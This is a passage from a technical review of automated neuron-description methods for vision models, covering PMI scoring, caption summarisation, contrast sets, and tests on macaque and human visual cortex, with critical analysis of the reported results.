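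The corpus also determines which descriptions count as generic. In a network trained only to recognise faces, "faces" might fit nearly every unit and so reveal almost nothing about any one of them. MILAN's prior comes from networks trained on ordinary objects and scenes, where "faces" is a fairly specific description, so PMI would penalise it only slightly.

PMI doesn't remove contextual bias either, because it compares descriptions with one another but uses no images on which the unit is inactive. If every exemplar of a unit that detects branches also contains a bird, "birds" is both specific and strongly associated with the exemplars, so it can have a high PMI.

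Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested weighted PMI as a way to score existing descriptions. They took the correct concept for a unit and doubled the number of images labelled with it by adding the label to random extra images. This imitates a description that is too broad, such as "animals" for a unit that responds only to dogs, so a good score should fall. Weighted PMI fell noticeably for only 58.84% of units, averaged over several vision and language models. It fell noticeably for 95.89% when they removed half of the correct labels to imitate a description that is too narrow.

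This is a weakness in a measure meant to discourage generic descriptions. It probably arises because the evidence comes only from the top images. If a unit responds to pets, its top images all fit both "pets" and "animals", so only the prior can separate the two labels. Oikarinen and colleagues call the result inconclusive because weighted PMI passed with some settings and failed with others. They tested scores for concepts, not MILAN's captioner, but MILAN probably has the same weakness because it also relies on the top images. Oikarinen and Weng report that a version of MILAN trained on ImageNet networks described a bus unit as "vehicles".

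### Whether later methods kept PMI

MAMI, by Fauzulhaq and colleagues, keeps MILAN's PMI objective. CLIP-Dissect also uses PMI, but to choose from its fixed list of concepts, and without training any models. In its basic version, Oikarinen and Weng use CLIP to estimate how well a concept t fits each of a unit's top 28 images, then multiply these probabilities to get p(t|B), where B is the set of images. For the prior, they average the same quantity over all the units in the layer:

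p(t) ≈ (1/|C|) Σ_j p(t|B_j),

where C is the set of units and B_j contains the top images for unit j. This would solve the problem with the face network, because "faces" would have a high prior in a layer full of face units.

Their preferred version, SoftWPMI, uses the top 100 images and gives slightly less weight to those further down the ranking. It also uses λ = 1, a high value that is safer with a fixed list because the list contains no garbled strings. SoftWPMI chose the correct class for 95.0% of units in the final layer of a ResNet-50, with the class names as the list and ImageNet's validation images as the probe dataset. The basic version was correct for 87.0%, and cosine similarity between the activations and CLIP's scores for only 15.9%. The comparison doesn't include SoftWPMI without the prior, so it doesn't show how much subtracting the prior contributes.

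SoftWPMI is still used for fixed lists. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) uses it to label neurons in vision transformers and adds a threshold so that neurons without a good match can be left out of the analysis.

Most newer free-text methods have dropped PMI. Bai and colleagues choose between candidate descriptions by generating images from each and measuring the unit's response to them. Ferrando and colleagues compare their methods with an existing top-image method, which samples a description from a vision-language model given the prompt and the images, without correcting for how common the text is. Their own methods, which steer the image encoder with the feature, don't correct for this either.

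Two methods from 2026 instead show the explainer captions for both high and low activations. Lad and colleagues ask a language model what distinguishes the captions of a neuron's 15 most activating images from those of its 15 least activating ones. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* gives the model captions of image patches with their activations on a scale from 0 to 10, and tells it that values near zero mean the neuron did not respond. Both methods give the explainer a reason to reject "animals" if animals also appear where the unit is inactive. MILAN's language model could not provide that reason because it was trained only on text.

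## Captioning each image and summarising the captions

Hernandez and colleagues paid for about 60,000 human descriptions because ordinary captioners describe one picture at a time. A cheaper method is to use an ordinary captioner to caption each of the images that activate a unit most, then work out what the captions have in common.

### Choosing one caption for a whole group

Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, captioned each image and summarised the captions two years before MILAN. They wanted to describe clusters of images that SeLa and MoCo, two networks trained without labels, represent as similar. Each network had 3,000 clusters. The same method would work for units, because the images that activate a unit above some threshold also form a group.

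They captioned every image with Att2in, an off-the-shelf captioner, and converted the captions into vectors with a language model called Sentence-BERT. The distance between two captions is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Each caption s in a cluster then gets the score

score(s) = (mean distance from s to the cluster's other captions) − (mean distance from s to captions outside the cluster),

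and the caption with the lowest score becomes the description of the whole cluster.

Suppose "a dog" has a mean distance of 0.30 inside the cluster and 0.60 outside it, while "dogs playing in the grass" has 0.35 and 0.80. Subtracting the outside distance from the inside distance gives scores of −0.30 and −0.45. The second caption is chosen because its score is lower, even though it is slightly less typical of the cluster. The subtraction penalises captions that would fit almost any image, much as the prior does in PMI.

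Laina and colleagues tested the descriptions by showing people a description and two images, only one of which came from the cluster. Excluding the most mixed clusters, people chose correctly 91% to 99% of the time with automatic descriptions and 94% to 99% with descriptions written by people. But this test is easy, because "dogs playing in the grass" is enough to tell a picture of a dog from a random picture. That caption described 21 SeLa clusters, and the 3,000 SeLa clusters had only 2,136 distinct descriptions. Some of these clusters may be almost the same. When the wrong image came from the most similar other cluster, even people who could see ten example images chose correctly only 55% to 75% of the time.

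The failures are more relevant to neurons. The images in one cluster shared a felt-like material, and the method described them as "tennis ball". It described another cluster, which was about black circles, as "cup of coffee". Laina and colleagues blame the captioner's training data, which rarely describes textures and patterns.

Reusing an existing caption makes this problem worse. If a group contained a tennis ball, a felt hat and a pool table, each caption would describe only one object, so the method could not produce a description of what the three have in common.

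### Writing a new phrase instead

In Describe-and-Dissect, Bai and colleagues use BLIP to caption each of the top images and crops separately, then have the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo write new text from the captions. The model first simplifies each caption, with an instruction to delete "any unnecessary details". It then receives the captions together and writes five candidate labels, each one to five words long, for what most of the captions share. Bai and colleagues choose between the candidates using generated images.

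The prompt contains two worked examples, with answers written by people. In one of them, the answer is "red-themed scenes".

| Caption, shortened | Something red? | A vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| A girl in a red tractor | Yes | Yes |
| A toy car on a red ottoman | Yes | Yes |
| A red dress with a silver belt | Yes | No |
| A red Chevrolet Camaro at a car show | Yes | Yes |
| A red spool of cable | Yes | No |

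None of the five captions contains the phrase "red-themed scenes", and the method of Laina and colleagues would have had to choose one of them, such as the Camaro caption.

The simplifying step could remove a detail that the captions share, because GPT-3.5 simplifies each caption separately. If it reduced the five captions in this example to "girl on a tractor", "toy car", "studded dress", "car on display" and "cable spool", the colour would be lost, and the best remaining summary would be "vehicles".

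The simplification is there because BLIP's captions are often messy. One in the prompt's other example includes "a red door and a red door in the middle of the picture". Removing this repetition is useful, but a model might also drop colour from a sentence about a tractor as an unnecessary detail.

### "Most, not necessarily all"

The instruction to cover "most, not necessarily all" of the similarities lets the language model ignore an odd caption. In the other worked example, four captions describe coloured backgrounds with various textures or patterns, and the fifth describes a white windmill. The answer is "multicolored textiles", which leaves out the windmill.

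But a description can fit most of the captions and still be wrong. In the red example, three of the five captions mention a vehicle, so "vehicles" would also satisfy the instruction. The person who wrote the answer preferred the property that all five share, and GPT-3.5 has to infer that preference from two examples.

The rule is least helpful when no specific phrase covers most of the captions. If half of a unit's images show fences and half show zebras, only a broad phrase like "striped things" covers a majority. The prompt calls for one label, with no option to answer that the images have nothing in common. This is probably why the method produces phrases like "patterned items", which Bai and colleagues report for a unit that is either polysemantic or impossible to interpret.

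The worked examples also seem to affect the wording. Bai and colleagues publish descriptions of 14 randomly selected units from the first two layers of a ResNet-50, with CIFAR-100's small photographs as probe images. Seven of the 14 descriptions contain "-themed", as in "blue-themed designs" and "green-themed imagery". This wording most likely comes from "red-themed scenes" in the prompt.

That is mostly a matter of style, but five of the 14 descriptions also contain the word "scenes", which is harder to justify for units with such small receptive fields. As with the "aquatic" unit, one described as "blue-themed oceanic scenes" may respond only to blue.

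### Replacing the parts

Bai and colleagues tested the contribution of each model by removing or replacing it.

Without GPT-3.5, the candidates are BLIP's captions. A unit that responds to the colour orange was then described as "pile of oranges", which fits only one of the images shown. This is the same failure as "tennis ball", and it is good evidence that the summarising step helps, although Bai and colleagues give only examples and no score.

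Bai and colleagues also replaced BLIP's captions with single words. CLIP picked the best match for each image from a list of 20,000 common English words, and GPT-3.5 summarised the words. In the final layer of ResNet-50, the average CLIP similarity between the descriptions and the true class names hardly changed, from 0.760 with captions to 0.758 with single words. This is an easy case for single words, since a word or two is often enough to name a class. In the middle layers, they found single words too limiting, but again they support this only with examples.

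Replacing BLIP with its successor, BLIP-2, produced similar descriptions for 200 units, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.87 between the two versions. But CLIP similarities between short texts tend to be high. In another test by Bai and colleagues, the single word "depictions" had an average similarity of 0.79 to human-written descriptions of 103 units. Still, 0.87 is above their 0.81 threshold for treating two candidate labels as duplicates.

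The comparison does not show which captioner gives more accurate descriptions. In two examples from early layers, BLIP-2 missed low-level features that BLIP had captured. A newer captioner is therefore not necessarily better for this purpose, especially if it has improved mostly at naming objects.

The largest reported gain came from changing the language model. The table shows how similar the descriptions were to the true class names, measured with CLIP and a second text model, MPNet. The first row comes from a separate experiment on the whole final layer.

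| Language model | Units | CLIP similarity | MPNet similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,000 | 0.760 | 0.459 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26 | 0.638 | 0.140 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 26 | 0.761 | 0.451 |
| LLaMA 2 | 26 | 0.741 | 0.473 |

On the 26 units, both alternatives did far better than GPT-3.5, but no better than GPT-3.5 had done across the whole layer. The odd result is the second row, where GPT-3.5 scored far below its average.

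Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.32. Even if the MPNet scores were spread as widely as possible between 0 and 1, the average of 26 random units would have a standard error of about 0.1. Either the 26 units were unusually hard for GPT-3.5, or something went wrong in that run, so the experiment is weak evidence that a better language model improves the descriptions by this much.

Finally, Bai and colleagues replaced both BLIP and GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o, which can process images. Judging from examples, they found the results similar in many cases, and sometimes worse when BLIP's captions were better than GPT-4o's. All of these models are now old, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a current model would do both jobs.

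### Cost

The full method takes about 38.8 seconds per unit on a Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2017. At that speed, the 2,048 units in the last block of a ResNet-50 would take about 22 hours, and the 131,072 dictionary features that Zhang and colleagues extracted from one layer would take about 59 days. Bai and colleagues had not optimised the code, and the work is easy to split between processors.

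The last step probably takes much of the time, because it generates 50 images for each unit, ten for each of the five candidates. Anyone willing to accept the first candidate can skip this step.

Captions of whole images can also be reused for every unit, because they do not depend on the unit. Researchers could caption a probe dataset of 50,000 images once, and each new unit would then need only a call to a language model. Crops and masked images differ from unit to unit, so they would need new captions each time.

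### What the captions leave out

The language model that writes the description receives only text, so if a unit responds to something the captions do not mention, it can at best guess it. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect it to matter most for purely visual properties in early layers, such as contrast or spatial arrangement.

The majority rule makes the loss worse, because a detail has to appear in most of the captions. Suppose a unit responds to animal ears, all ten of its top images show ears, and each caption has the same independent chance of mentioning them.

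| Chance that one caption mentions the ears | Chance that at least 6 of 10 captions do |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015% |
| 30% | 5% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 90% | 99.8% |

A language model does not strictly count how often the captions mention each feature, but its summary tends to reflect the most frequent ones. If a captioner names the animal nine times out of ten and the ears one time in ten, the resulting description will almost always be of the animal.

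Bai and colleagues judged from the top images of one layer 3 unit that it responds to animal ears, but the description left out the ears and included the word "resting". The word may have come from the captions, since captioners often say what an animal is doing. For a layer 4 unit that seems to respond to patterns of lines, the method missed the lines because they were part of plants and other natural objects. For another layer 3 unit, it focused on one element of the top images.

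When the captions contain little information, a unit's label can come from the prompt instead. To sort the units of the aerial-image network Tile2Vec into types of land cover, Bai and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a label related to landscapes or satellite imagery and told it to "Be confident and do not be vague". A language model that follows these instructions will give a landscape label even when the captions don't support one.

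### Pipelines with newer captioners

BLIP writes a general caption of the image it receives. Newer vision-language models also follow instructions, so researchers can ask them about a particular region. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) use this to describe dictionary features from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They mask each top image except for the active patches and a one-patch border, then ask Qwen3-VL-8B what the visible region shows. A text-only model, Qwen3-30B, summarises the answers. In the animal ears example, the captioner would receive mainly the ears, so it would be much more likely to mention them.

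Liao and colleagues split the work because it is hard for one model to recognise fragments, ignore noise, compare many images and find the common idea in a single step. They compared their two-step pipeline with a vision-language model that summarises the images directly. For features from layer 5, the pipeline identified a concept 98.8% of the time and the direct method 66.4%.

These percentages measure how often each method produces a valid summary, not how often the summary is correct. A method like Describe-and-Dissect, which always has to give a label, could score close to 100% with vague labels such as "patterned items". Some features may also have no common concept, so giving no answer would be right. The direct method did often fail to give a usable answer, but part of the gap may come from the 30-billion-parameter model that writes the summaries in the two-step version.

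Liao and colleagues also select the images in a way that favours tidy answers. They divide each image into regions by grouping patches that are close together and strongly linked by the model's attention. They then rank images by

mean activation × highest IoU between the active patches and any one region.

An image therefore ranks low if the feature is active on scattered patches, however strong the activation. They illustrate this with three images for a feature they associate with rice. The image with the strongest activation shows a shelf similar in colour to the rice, and they treat it as spurious. But if the feature responds to that colour, the shelf is the most informative image of the three, and removing it makes the description "rice" look better supported than it is.

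*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a pipeline that keeps such images. Its language model receives a separate caption and activation for each cell of a grid. If a feature responded to ears, the captions of cells containing an ear would have high activations and those of cells containing a paw would have low ones, so the language model could infer that the ears matter. The captions do not depend on the feature, so researchers can reuse them for other features. However, the size of the cells strongly affects the explanations, since a small cell might contain only brown fur, while a large one might contain the whole dog.

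*Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (2025) gives a single multimodal model each image together with its caption. The captions can help the model recognise what is in the images, and it can still use details that the captions omit. The model is asked whether "all the instances" share a pattern, which is stricter than "most", but it must answer with exactly one pattern. As in Describe-and-Dissect, it therefore has no permitted way to report that it found nothing.

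Another remedy is to make the captions much longer, as Lad and colleagues do for simulated neurons in the visual cortex.

### Adding a contrast set

A summary can describe the top images accurately without distinguishing them from other images. In *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) look for a description that is true more often of one set of images, A, than of another set, B. They did not study neurons, but A could be a unit's top images and B images that leave the unit inactive.

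The VisDiff method uses BLIP-2 to caption 20 random images from each of two sets, A and B. GPT-4 reads both lists of captions and proposes ten concepts that fit A better than B. After three rounds with different samples, CLIP scores how well each concept matches every image in both sets. VisDiff ranks the concepts by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random image from A matches the concept better than a random image from B.

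To test it, Dunlap and colleagues assembled 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. There are 50 pairs at each of three levels of difficulty, plus 37 that differ mostly in style or setting, such as sketches and photographs. The easy pairs include dogs and cats in a park, and the hard ones include people practising yoga and people meditating in the mountains. The table gives the score of the top-ranked description, where a perfect match counts as 1 and a partial match as 0.5. CLIP ranks the descriptions in every row.

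| Source of the descriptions | Easy | Medium | Hard | Style or setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 captions, GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| BLIP-2 captions, GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| LLaVA-1.5 captions, GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4V, all images in one grid | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

The first two rows are a better test of the language model than the 26 units in Describe-and-Dissect. GPT-4 scored 0.07 or 0.08 higher than GPT-3.5 on the easy and medium pairs, about the same on the hard ones and lower on style. A stronger language model helps somewhat, but these gains are much smaller than the jump from 0.14 to 0.45.

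Longer captions did not clearly help either. LLaVA-1.5's captions averaged 391 characters, compared with 41 for BLIP-2's, but scored 0.10 lower on the hard pairs. They may have contained more irrelevant detail for GPT-4 to sort through. Adding more captions raised scores up to 20 captions per set, then lowered them. Both results come from 2023 models, and current models handle long inputs much better.

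Dunlap and colleagues' claim that captions beat images as input by a large margin holds for LLaVA-1.5, which scored only 0.28 on the hard pairs when given the images directly, but not for GPT-4V. Given the images directly, GPT-4V did better than the caption method on the easy and style pairs and was 0.04 behind on the hard ones, or two pairs out of 50. GPT-4V also had to work from 40 small pictures pasted into a single image, which removes fine detail.

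VisDiff works fairly well on mixed sets, which is encouraging for units whose top images are not all of one kind. When Dunlap and colleagues swapped 30% of the images between the two sets, the top description still scored 0.49 on the hard pairs, compared with 0.63 without swapping.

However, a contrast set doesn't help when the captions omit the relevant detail. VisDiff failed to distinguish buttercream cupcakes from fondant ones because the captions were too generic to mention the topping. Dunlap and colleagues suggest prompting the captioner for details that matter in the domain. That works when someone knows what to ask about, but often nobody does for a unit in the middle of a network. GPT-4 also sometimes described the captions instead of the images. For a set of bonsai pictures, it proposed that the captions repeated the word "bonsai".

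The choice of contrast images matters a great deal for neurons. If a unit responds to branches but its top images all contain birds, a random contrast set B will contain few birds, so "birds" will separate the two sets very well and reinforce the contextual bias. To expose this bias, B has to include birds without branches. FALCON, an earlier method discussed by Bai and colleagues, looks for images that resemble the top images but activate the unit only weakly.

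For the unit that responds to grass around animals, B needs to contain both empty lawns and animals indoors. If it contained only empty lawns, the difference would be "animals", and if it contained only animals indoors, the difference would be "grass". If B were half of each, "grass" and "animals" would each be true of every image in A and half of those in B, so a perfect judge would give each an AUROC of 0.75 and "grass around animals" a score of 1. CLIP is an imperfect judge, and Dunlap and colleagues note that it often ranks descriptions of position, such as "a plant to the left of the couch", too low.

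## Dense captions and least-activating images, tested on the visual cortex

A language model can only summarise what the captions mention, so making the captions much longer may improve its summaries. Lad and colleagues did this for neurons in two areas of the macaque visual cortex, V1 and V4. V1 is the first cortical area to process visual input, and its neurons respond to things like edges at a particular angle. V4 is a mid-level area whose neurons respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture.

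### Digital twins

In these experiments, a monkey saw between 7,500 and 15,000 different images per recording session, whereas ImageNet contains more than a million. Lad and colleagues therefore use digital twins, which are networks trained to predict how a recorded neuron responds to an image. A trained twin can produce a prediction for any image, including those the monkey never saw.

To build the twins, they start with a network trained on images and fit weights that turn its activations into each neuron's recorded responses. The V4 twins are linear combinations of activations from layer 3 of a ResNet-50, whose weights stay fixed. The V1 twins use the first layer of a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXt, which they train further on the recordings.

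The analysis included only neurons whose predicted responses to new images had a correlation above 0.4 with their real responses, averaged over repeated viewings. This left 438 neurons in V1 (84% of those recorded) and 205 in V4 (52%). The V4 results therefore leave out nearly half of the recorded neurons, which may be harder to describe.

They then ran 1.2 million ImageNet images through the twins and took the 15 most activating images for each neuron. For many neurons, they also took the 15 least activating. This makes sense only if the neuron fires steadily at rest, because a neuron that is almost silent can't be suppressed much further. They chose which neurons to include by the skewness of their responses, which is high when a few images produce far larger responses than the rest. The 343 neurons in V1 and 166 in V4 with a skewness below 2 qualified.

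### Captions detailed enough to redraw the image

Gemini 3.0 Pro, a vision-language model, writes a dense caption of one long paragraph for each image. Its instructions are to write "as if someone must recreate the image from your words alone" and to include precise shades, materials, textures, lighting, proportions and the position of each object. Dense captions should contain many of the details that BLIP's one-line captions omit, such as an animal's ears.

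Lad and colleagues checked the captions by having the image generator Imagen 4.0 redraw images from them. They compared the redrawn images with the originals using DINOv3, a vision model that turns images into vectors. The redrawn images were much more similar to their originals than to 100 random images. For example, the redrawn image of a German shepherd showed the same breed in the same pose.

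This test is easy to pass, because an image generated from the short caption "a German shepherd" would also be more similar to the original than to a random photograph. The test shows that the dense captions preserve the main content, but not that they preserve more of what matters to a neuron than short captions would. Lad and colleagues did not run their method with short captions, so we don't know how much the extra detail helps.

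### From captions to a hypothesis

Gemini then reads the 15 captions and writes a paragraph about what the neuron responds to, which Lad and colleagues call a semantic hypothesis. They prompt Gemini to use concrete visual terms, such as "a thin curved metallic edge" instead of "a tool", and to describe how large the feature is, where it appears, and what can vary without reducing the response. Describe-and-Dissect, by contrast, allows only one to five words.

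The V1 hypotheses mostly describe oriented edges, how fine a pattern is, and whether it is light on dark or dark on light. Neuroscientists had established these properties decades earlier. Lad and colleagues see the match as a check on the method because they gave Gemini no information about V1. The result is encouraging, but the prompt specifically asks about orientation, size and contrast, so Gemini was likely to mention them anyway.

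The paper is less clear about how Gemini uses the least activating images. According to the methods section, Gemini looks for features that distinguish the two sets of captions. But the printed prompt contains only captions of strongly activating images, and a figure caption describes summarising each set separately. If Gemini summarised the two sets separately, the least activating images produced a second description, of what suppresses the neuron, but did not help correct the first. Gemini could still write "animals" for a neuron that responds to grass, even if animals appeared in both sets of images.

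### Testing the hypotheses on the twins

Gemini writes 15 varied image prompts from each hypothesis, and Imagen generates one image per prompt. Lad and colleagues rotate each image by up to a full turn, shift it slightly and change its size by up to 10%, keeping the version with the strongest predicted effect. They then rank the twin's response against its responses to the 1.2 million ImageNet images. As a control, they make the same adjustments to random images. The table gives the percentage of neurons that reached each threshold.

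| Area | Hypothesis | Threshold | Generated images | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | What excites the neuron | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | What excites the neuron | Above 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4 | What suppresses the neuron | Below 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V4 | What suppresses the neuron | Below 1st percentile | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1 | What excites the neuron | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
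| V1 | What excites the neuron | Above 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1 | What suppresses the neuron | Below 10th percentile | 59.5% | 43.8% |
| V1 | What suppresses the neuron | Below 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1 | What suppresses the neuron | Below 1st percentile | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The figures for random images are suspiciously low. According to the paper, the table uses the best generated image for each neuron, which gives each hypothesis 15 chances. The best of 15 random ImageNet images should exceed the 95th percentile for 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%, of neurons, even without any rotation. The reported figure is 8.8%, so the random images can't have had the same 15 chances.

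The paper mentions median percentiles elsewhere. If both columns use medians, the comparison is fair. If only the generated images got 15 chances, a fairer comparison for V4 would be 96% against at least 54% at the 95th percentile, and 84% against at least 14% at the 99th. Either way, the hypotheses clearly contain information about the neurons, but their advantage may be smaller than it looks.

The rotation also makes the test easier for V1. A V1 neuron may respond to edges at 30 degrees and hardly at all to edges at 90. If the hypothesis gives the wrong angle, the search will turn the image until the edge is at the right one. Lad and colleagues include the full rotation because the image generator can't reliably draw an edge at a given angle. This is reasonable, but it means the 96.1% for V1 doesn't measure whether the descriptions get the orientation right.

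### Why suppression in V1 was harder to describe

Suppression in V1 seems to be all or nothing. Of the neurons that reached the bottom 10%, four in five also reached the bottom 1%. The other 40% of neurons didn't reach the bottom 10%. With random images, 44% of neurons reached it. It seems more likely that some descriptions work well and others are of no use than that every description is slightly imprecise, because we would expect slight imprecision to produce a more gradual decline.

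Lad and colleagues suggest that a V1 neuron may be suppressed by many different things, too many for one paragraph to cover. If the 15 images show several unrelated patterns, a summary that blends them may match none. They also suggest that language and image generators handle precise angles and fine patterns poorly. But this weakness should make excitation at least as hard to describe as suppression, and the excitation results for V1 are about as good as those for V4.

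### A test on the twin, not the animal

No monkey saw the generated images, so a hypothesis could pass by describing a quirk of the twin that the real neuron lacks. *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4* (Willeke et al.) gives some reason to trust the twins. It found that images optimised on similar twins excited real V4 neurons more than matched natural images did, though those images were not generated from text. *A tale of two tails* also reports that neurons in the primate visual cortex have both preferred and "anti-preferred" images, so suppression by particular features is probably not just an artefact of these twins.

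A more general concern is that almost every stage involves ImageNet or similar photographs. The probe images come from ImageNet, the network inside the V4 twins learned from images of this kind, and Gemini and Imagen were probably trained on many such photographs too. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the method might do worse on drawings or scientific images.

### How much information the text loses

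Lad and colleagues also tested whether neurons that respond similarly have similar descriptions. For every pair of neurons, they calculated the similarity between the predicted neural responses to each neuron's top images. They did the same for vectors made from the images, the captions and the hypotheses, then correlated each set of similarities with the neural one.

| Compared with neural activity | V1 | V4 |
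|---|---|---|
| Top images | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Dense captions of those images | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Hypotheses | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Images generated from the hypotheses | 0.34 | 0.43 |

The correlation falls when captions replace the images. Summarising 15 captions into one hypothesis lowers it no further in V4, but cuts it by more than half in V1. Summarising therefore seems to do more harm than captioning for the edges and fine patterns in V1, and less harm for the more complex features in V4.

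Some of this apparent loss comes from the measurement. The generated images contain no information about the neuron beyond what is in the hypotheses, yet they correlate more strongly with neural activity. So the small language model that converts the hypotheses into vectors probably loses some of their content.

Lad and colleagues give two reasons for using text despite the loss. Vision-language models are poor at comparing many images at once, especially when the images share only an angle or a contour, while language models are good at summarising many texts. They also expect the model to invent fewer similarities when it works from captions. They cite other studies for both points, but did not test whether Gemini's hypotheses got worse when it was given the 15 images directly.

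### Describing voxels in the human brain

Captioning can also be tested on real brain responses. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing many neurons. *LaVCa* (Matsuyama, Nishimoto and Takagi, 2025) described voxels in four people who had each seen about 10,000 photographs.

For each voxel, the method fits weights w so that w · x predicts the voxel's activity, where x is the CLIP vector of a photograph. This is a simple linear version of a digital twin. From 1.7 million other images, the method selects the 50 with the highest predicted activity, and MiniCPM-V, a vision-language model, writes a short caption for each. GPT-4o then lists five concepts that the captions share, using a prompt adapted from VisDiff. A filter removes concepts that match w poorly, and another model combines the rest into a sentence.

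To score a description, Matsuyama and colleagues compare it with human captions of photographs held back from training. If the description is accurate, photographs whose captions resemble it should produce more activity in the voxel. The score is the rank correlation between this similarity and the measured activity. It averaged 0.264 over the 5,000 best-predicted voxels in each person. *BrainSCUBA* (2023), an earlier method that generates a caption from the voxel's weights without summarising several captions, scored 0.226, and descriptions shuffled between voxels scored about 0.04. The linear model reached a correlation of about 0.50, so the descriptions capture a useful part, but far from all, of what it predicts.

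Summarising the captions worked better than using only the caption of the single best image, which scored 0.224. The summary scored about as well as a much longer text made by joining the captions. Captioner quality made little difference, since replacing MiniCPM-V with the older BLIP lowered the average only from 0.264 to 0.261.

Detailed captions may still be needed. Both captioners wrote short captions, and the human captions used for scoring are short too. If a voxel responds to eyes, a description that mentions eyes may score no better than one that mentions a person, because the human captions rarely mention eyes. Matsuyama and colleagues suspect that their scores were lower in face-selective regions partly because details such as eyes and noses were missing.

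### Several concepts in one voxel

Matsuyama and colleagues also found that most voxels' descriptions cover several subjects. They sorted the nouns from each brain region's descriptions into six clusters and counted how many clusters were represented in each voxel's description. In the occipital face area, a region associated with faces, most voxels' descriptions included nouns from three or more clusters, and only about 1.5% included nouns from one. One description combined food packaging, a smiling person and a cartoon character.

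Voxels probably respond to several things, since each contains so many neurons. But the method always generates five distinct concepts per voxel, so it would find variety even in a voxel that responds only to faces. The scores are better evidence. They averaged 0.253 with one concept, 0.264 with five and 0.257 with ten, so using more than one concept helps slightly.

Joining the concepts into a sentence can also add something false. In slides on *LaVCa*, Matsuyama, Nishimoto and Takagi (2026) show the concepts "white animal" and "smiling child" becoming a sentence in which the child hugs the animal, though none of the listed concepts includes hugging. Other sentences are hardly readable, such as "Car boot handbag baked in good polka dot patterned bicycle dessert." That description scored 0.064, while *BrainSCUBA*'s clear sentence about a bicycle leaning against a wall scored 0.009. A description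 can score higher for containing relevant words even when it makes no sense as a sentence.

There is good evidence that the differences between voxels are real. When Matsuyama and colleagues shuffled the descriptions among the voxels of the occipital face area, the average score fell from 0.095 to 0.028. If all these voxels simply responded to faces, shuffling would have made little difference.

### Applying this to artificial units

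Each V4 twin is a weighted combination of ResNet-50 activations, so the results of Lad and colleagues already apply to some directions in an artificial network. But they chose those directions to match monkey neurons and dropped the ones that matched badly, so the success rate could be quite different for ordinary channels or dictionary features.

Artificial units are simpler to test because researchers can run the generated images through the network itself instead of a twin. This removes the main weakness of the macaque study. For units that respond to a particular angle, researchers should leave out the full rotation, or the test will again ignore the angle.

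Least-activating images are harder to use. Dictionary features and many convolutional channels pass through a ReLU, so, like the neurons that are silent at rest, they have thousands of images tied at zero, and any choice of the bottom 15 is arbitrary. Ranking by the value before the ReLU would break the ties, but a description of the lowest images would then reflect differences that don't affect the rest of the network, which receives zero whether the value is −1 or −10.

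Some units, such as the outputs of a linear layer, do have meaningful negative values. Even for these, the lowest-activating images may not be the most useful comparison. For the grass unit, they could show city streets at night, which are completely different from the top images. Empty lawns would be more informative, but they might leave the unit close to zero.

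## Prompting a vision-language model with all the images at once

A vision-language model can receive all of a unit's exemplars in one prompt and write the description without captioning each image first. If the unit responds to animal ears, which separate captions tend to leave out, the model can detect that the ears stay the same while the animals differ. It can also compare things that are hard to put into words, such as the grain of a surface.

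The drawback is that the same model also has to find what the images have in common, and in the comparison by Liao and colleagues it often failed to give a usable answer. There are also no captions to check for the source of the error when a description is wrong.

### From 46,684 images to one phrase

Zhang and colleagues built the best-known version of this method. They used LLaVA-OneVision-72B to describe dictionary features from the 25th layer of a smaller vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT-8B. That layer is in the language part of the model, where image patches and words pass through the same layers. Both models are now old.

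1. They run 46,684 images through LLaVA-NeXT and record the features' activations at each image's 576 patches. Since at most 256 of the 131,072 features are active at a patch, they store about 7 billion values instead of 3.5 trillion.
2. For each feature, they average the activation over the 576 patches and keep the five images with the highest averages.
3. They black out the patches where the feature is inactive.
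4. They give the explainer all five masked images and ask what the visible regions have in common. If it finds no meaningful pattern, or only a few scattered spots are visible, it should answer that it is unable to produce a description.

The reported results cover 5,000 features, or 3.8% of the total. For IoU, a small language model shortened each description to a phrase, and a segmentation system marked the matching area in the images. A 70-billion-parameter language model sorted the descriptions into six types. The CLIP scores are cosine similarities multiplied by 100.

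| Type of description | IoU | CLIP score | CLIP score on random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.20 | 24.4 | 18.1 |
| Object | 0.19 | 24.0 | 18.2 |
| Part | 0.21 | 23.5 | 18.1 |
| Material | 0.39 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
| Texture | 0.21 | 20.9 | 18.4 |
| Colour | 0.10 | 20.3 | 19.6 |
| All | 0.20 | 23.6 | 18.2 |

On random images, the average IoU was only 0.005, but this baseline is easy to beat. The average feature is active at about one patch per image, so many features will be inactive on a random image, and their IoU will be zero however good the description is. A harder test is to compare the right description with a wrong one on the feature's own top images. In the control by Ferrando and colleagues, steering with random directions still produced descriptions with an IoU of 0.149 on such images, compared with 0.204 for steering with the real features. They used different models, so the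 figures don't transfer exactly, but the fortyfold gap that Zhang and colleagues report is probably due more to the random images than to the descriptions.

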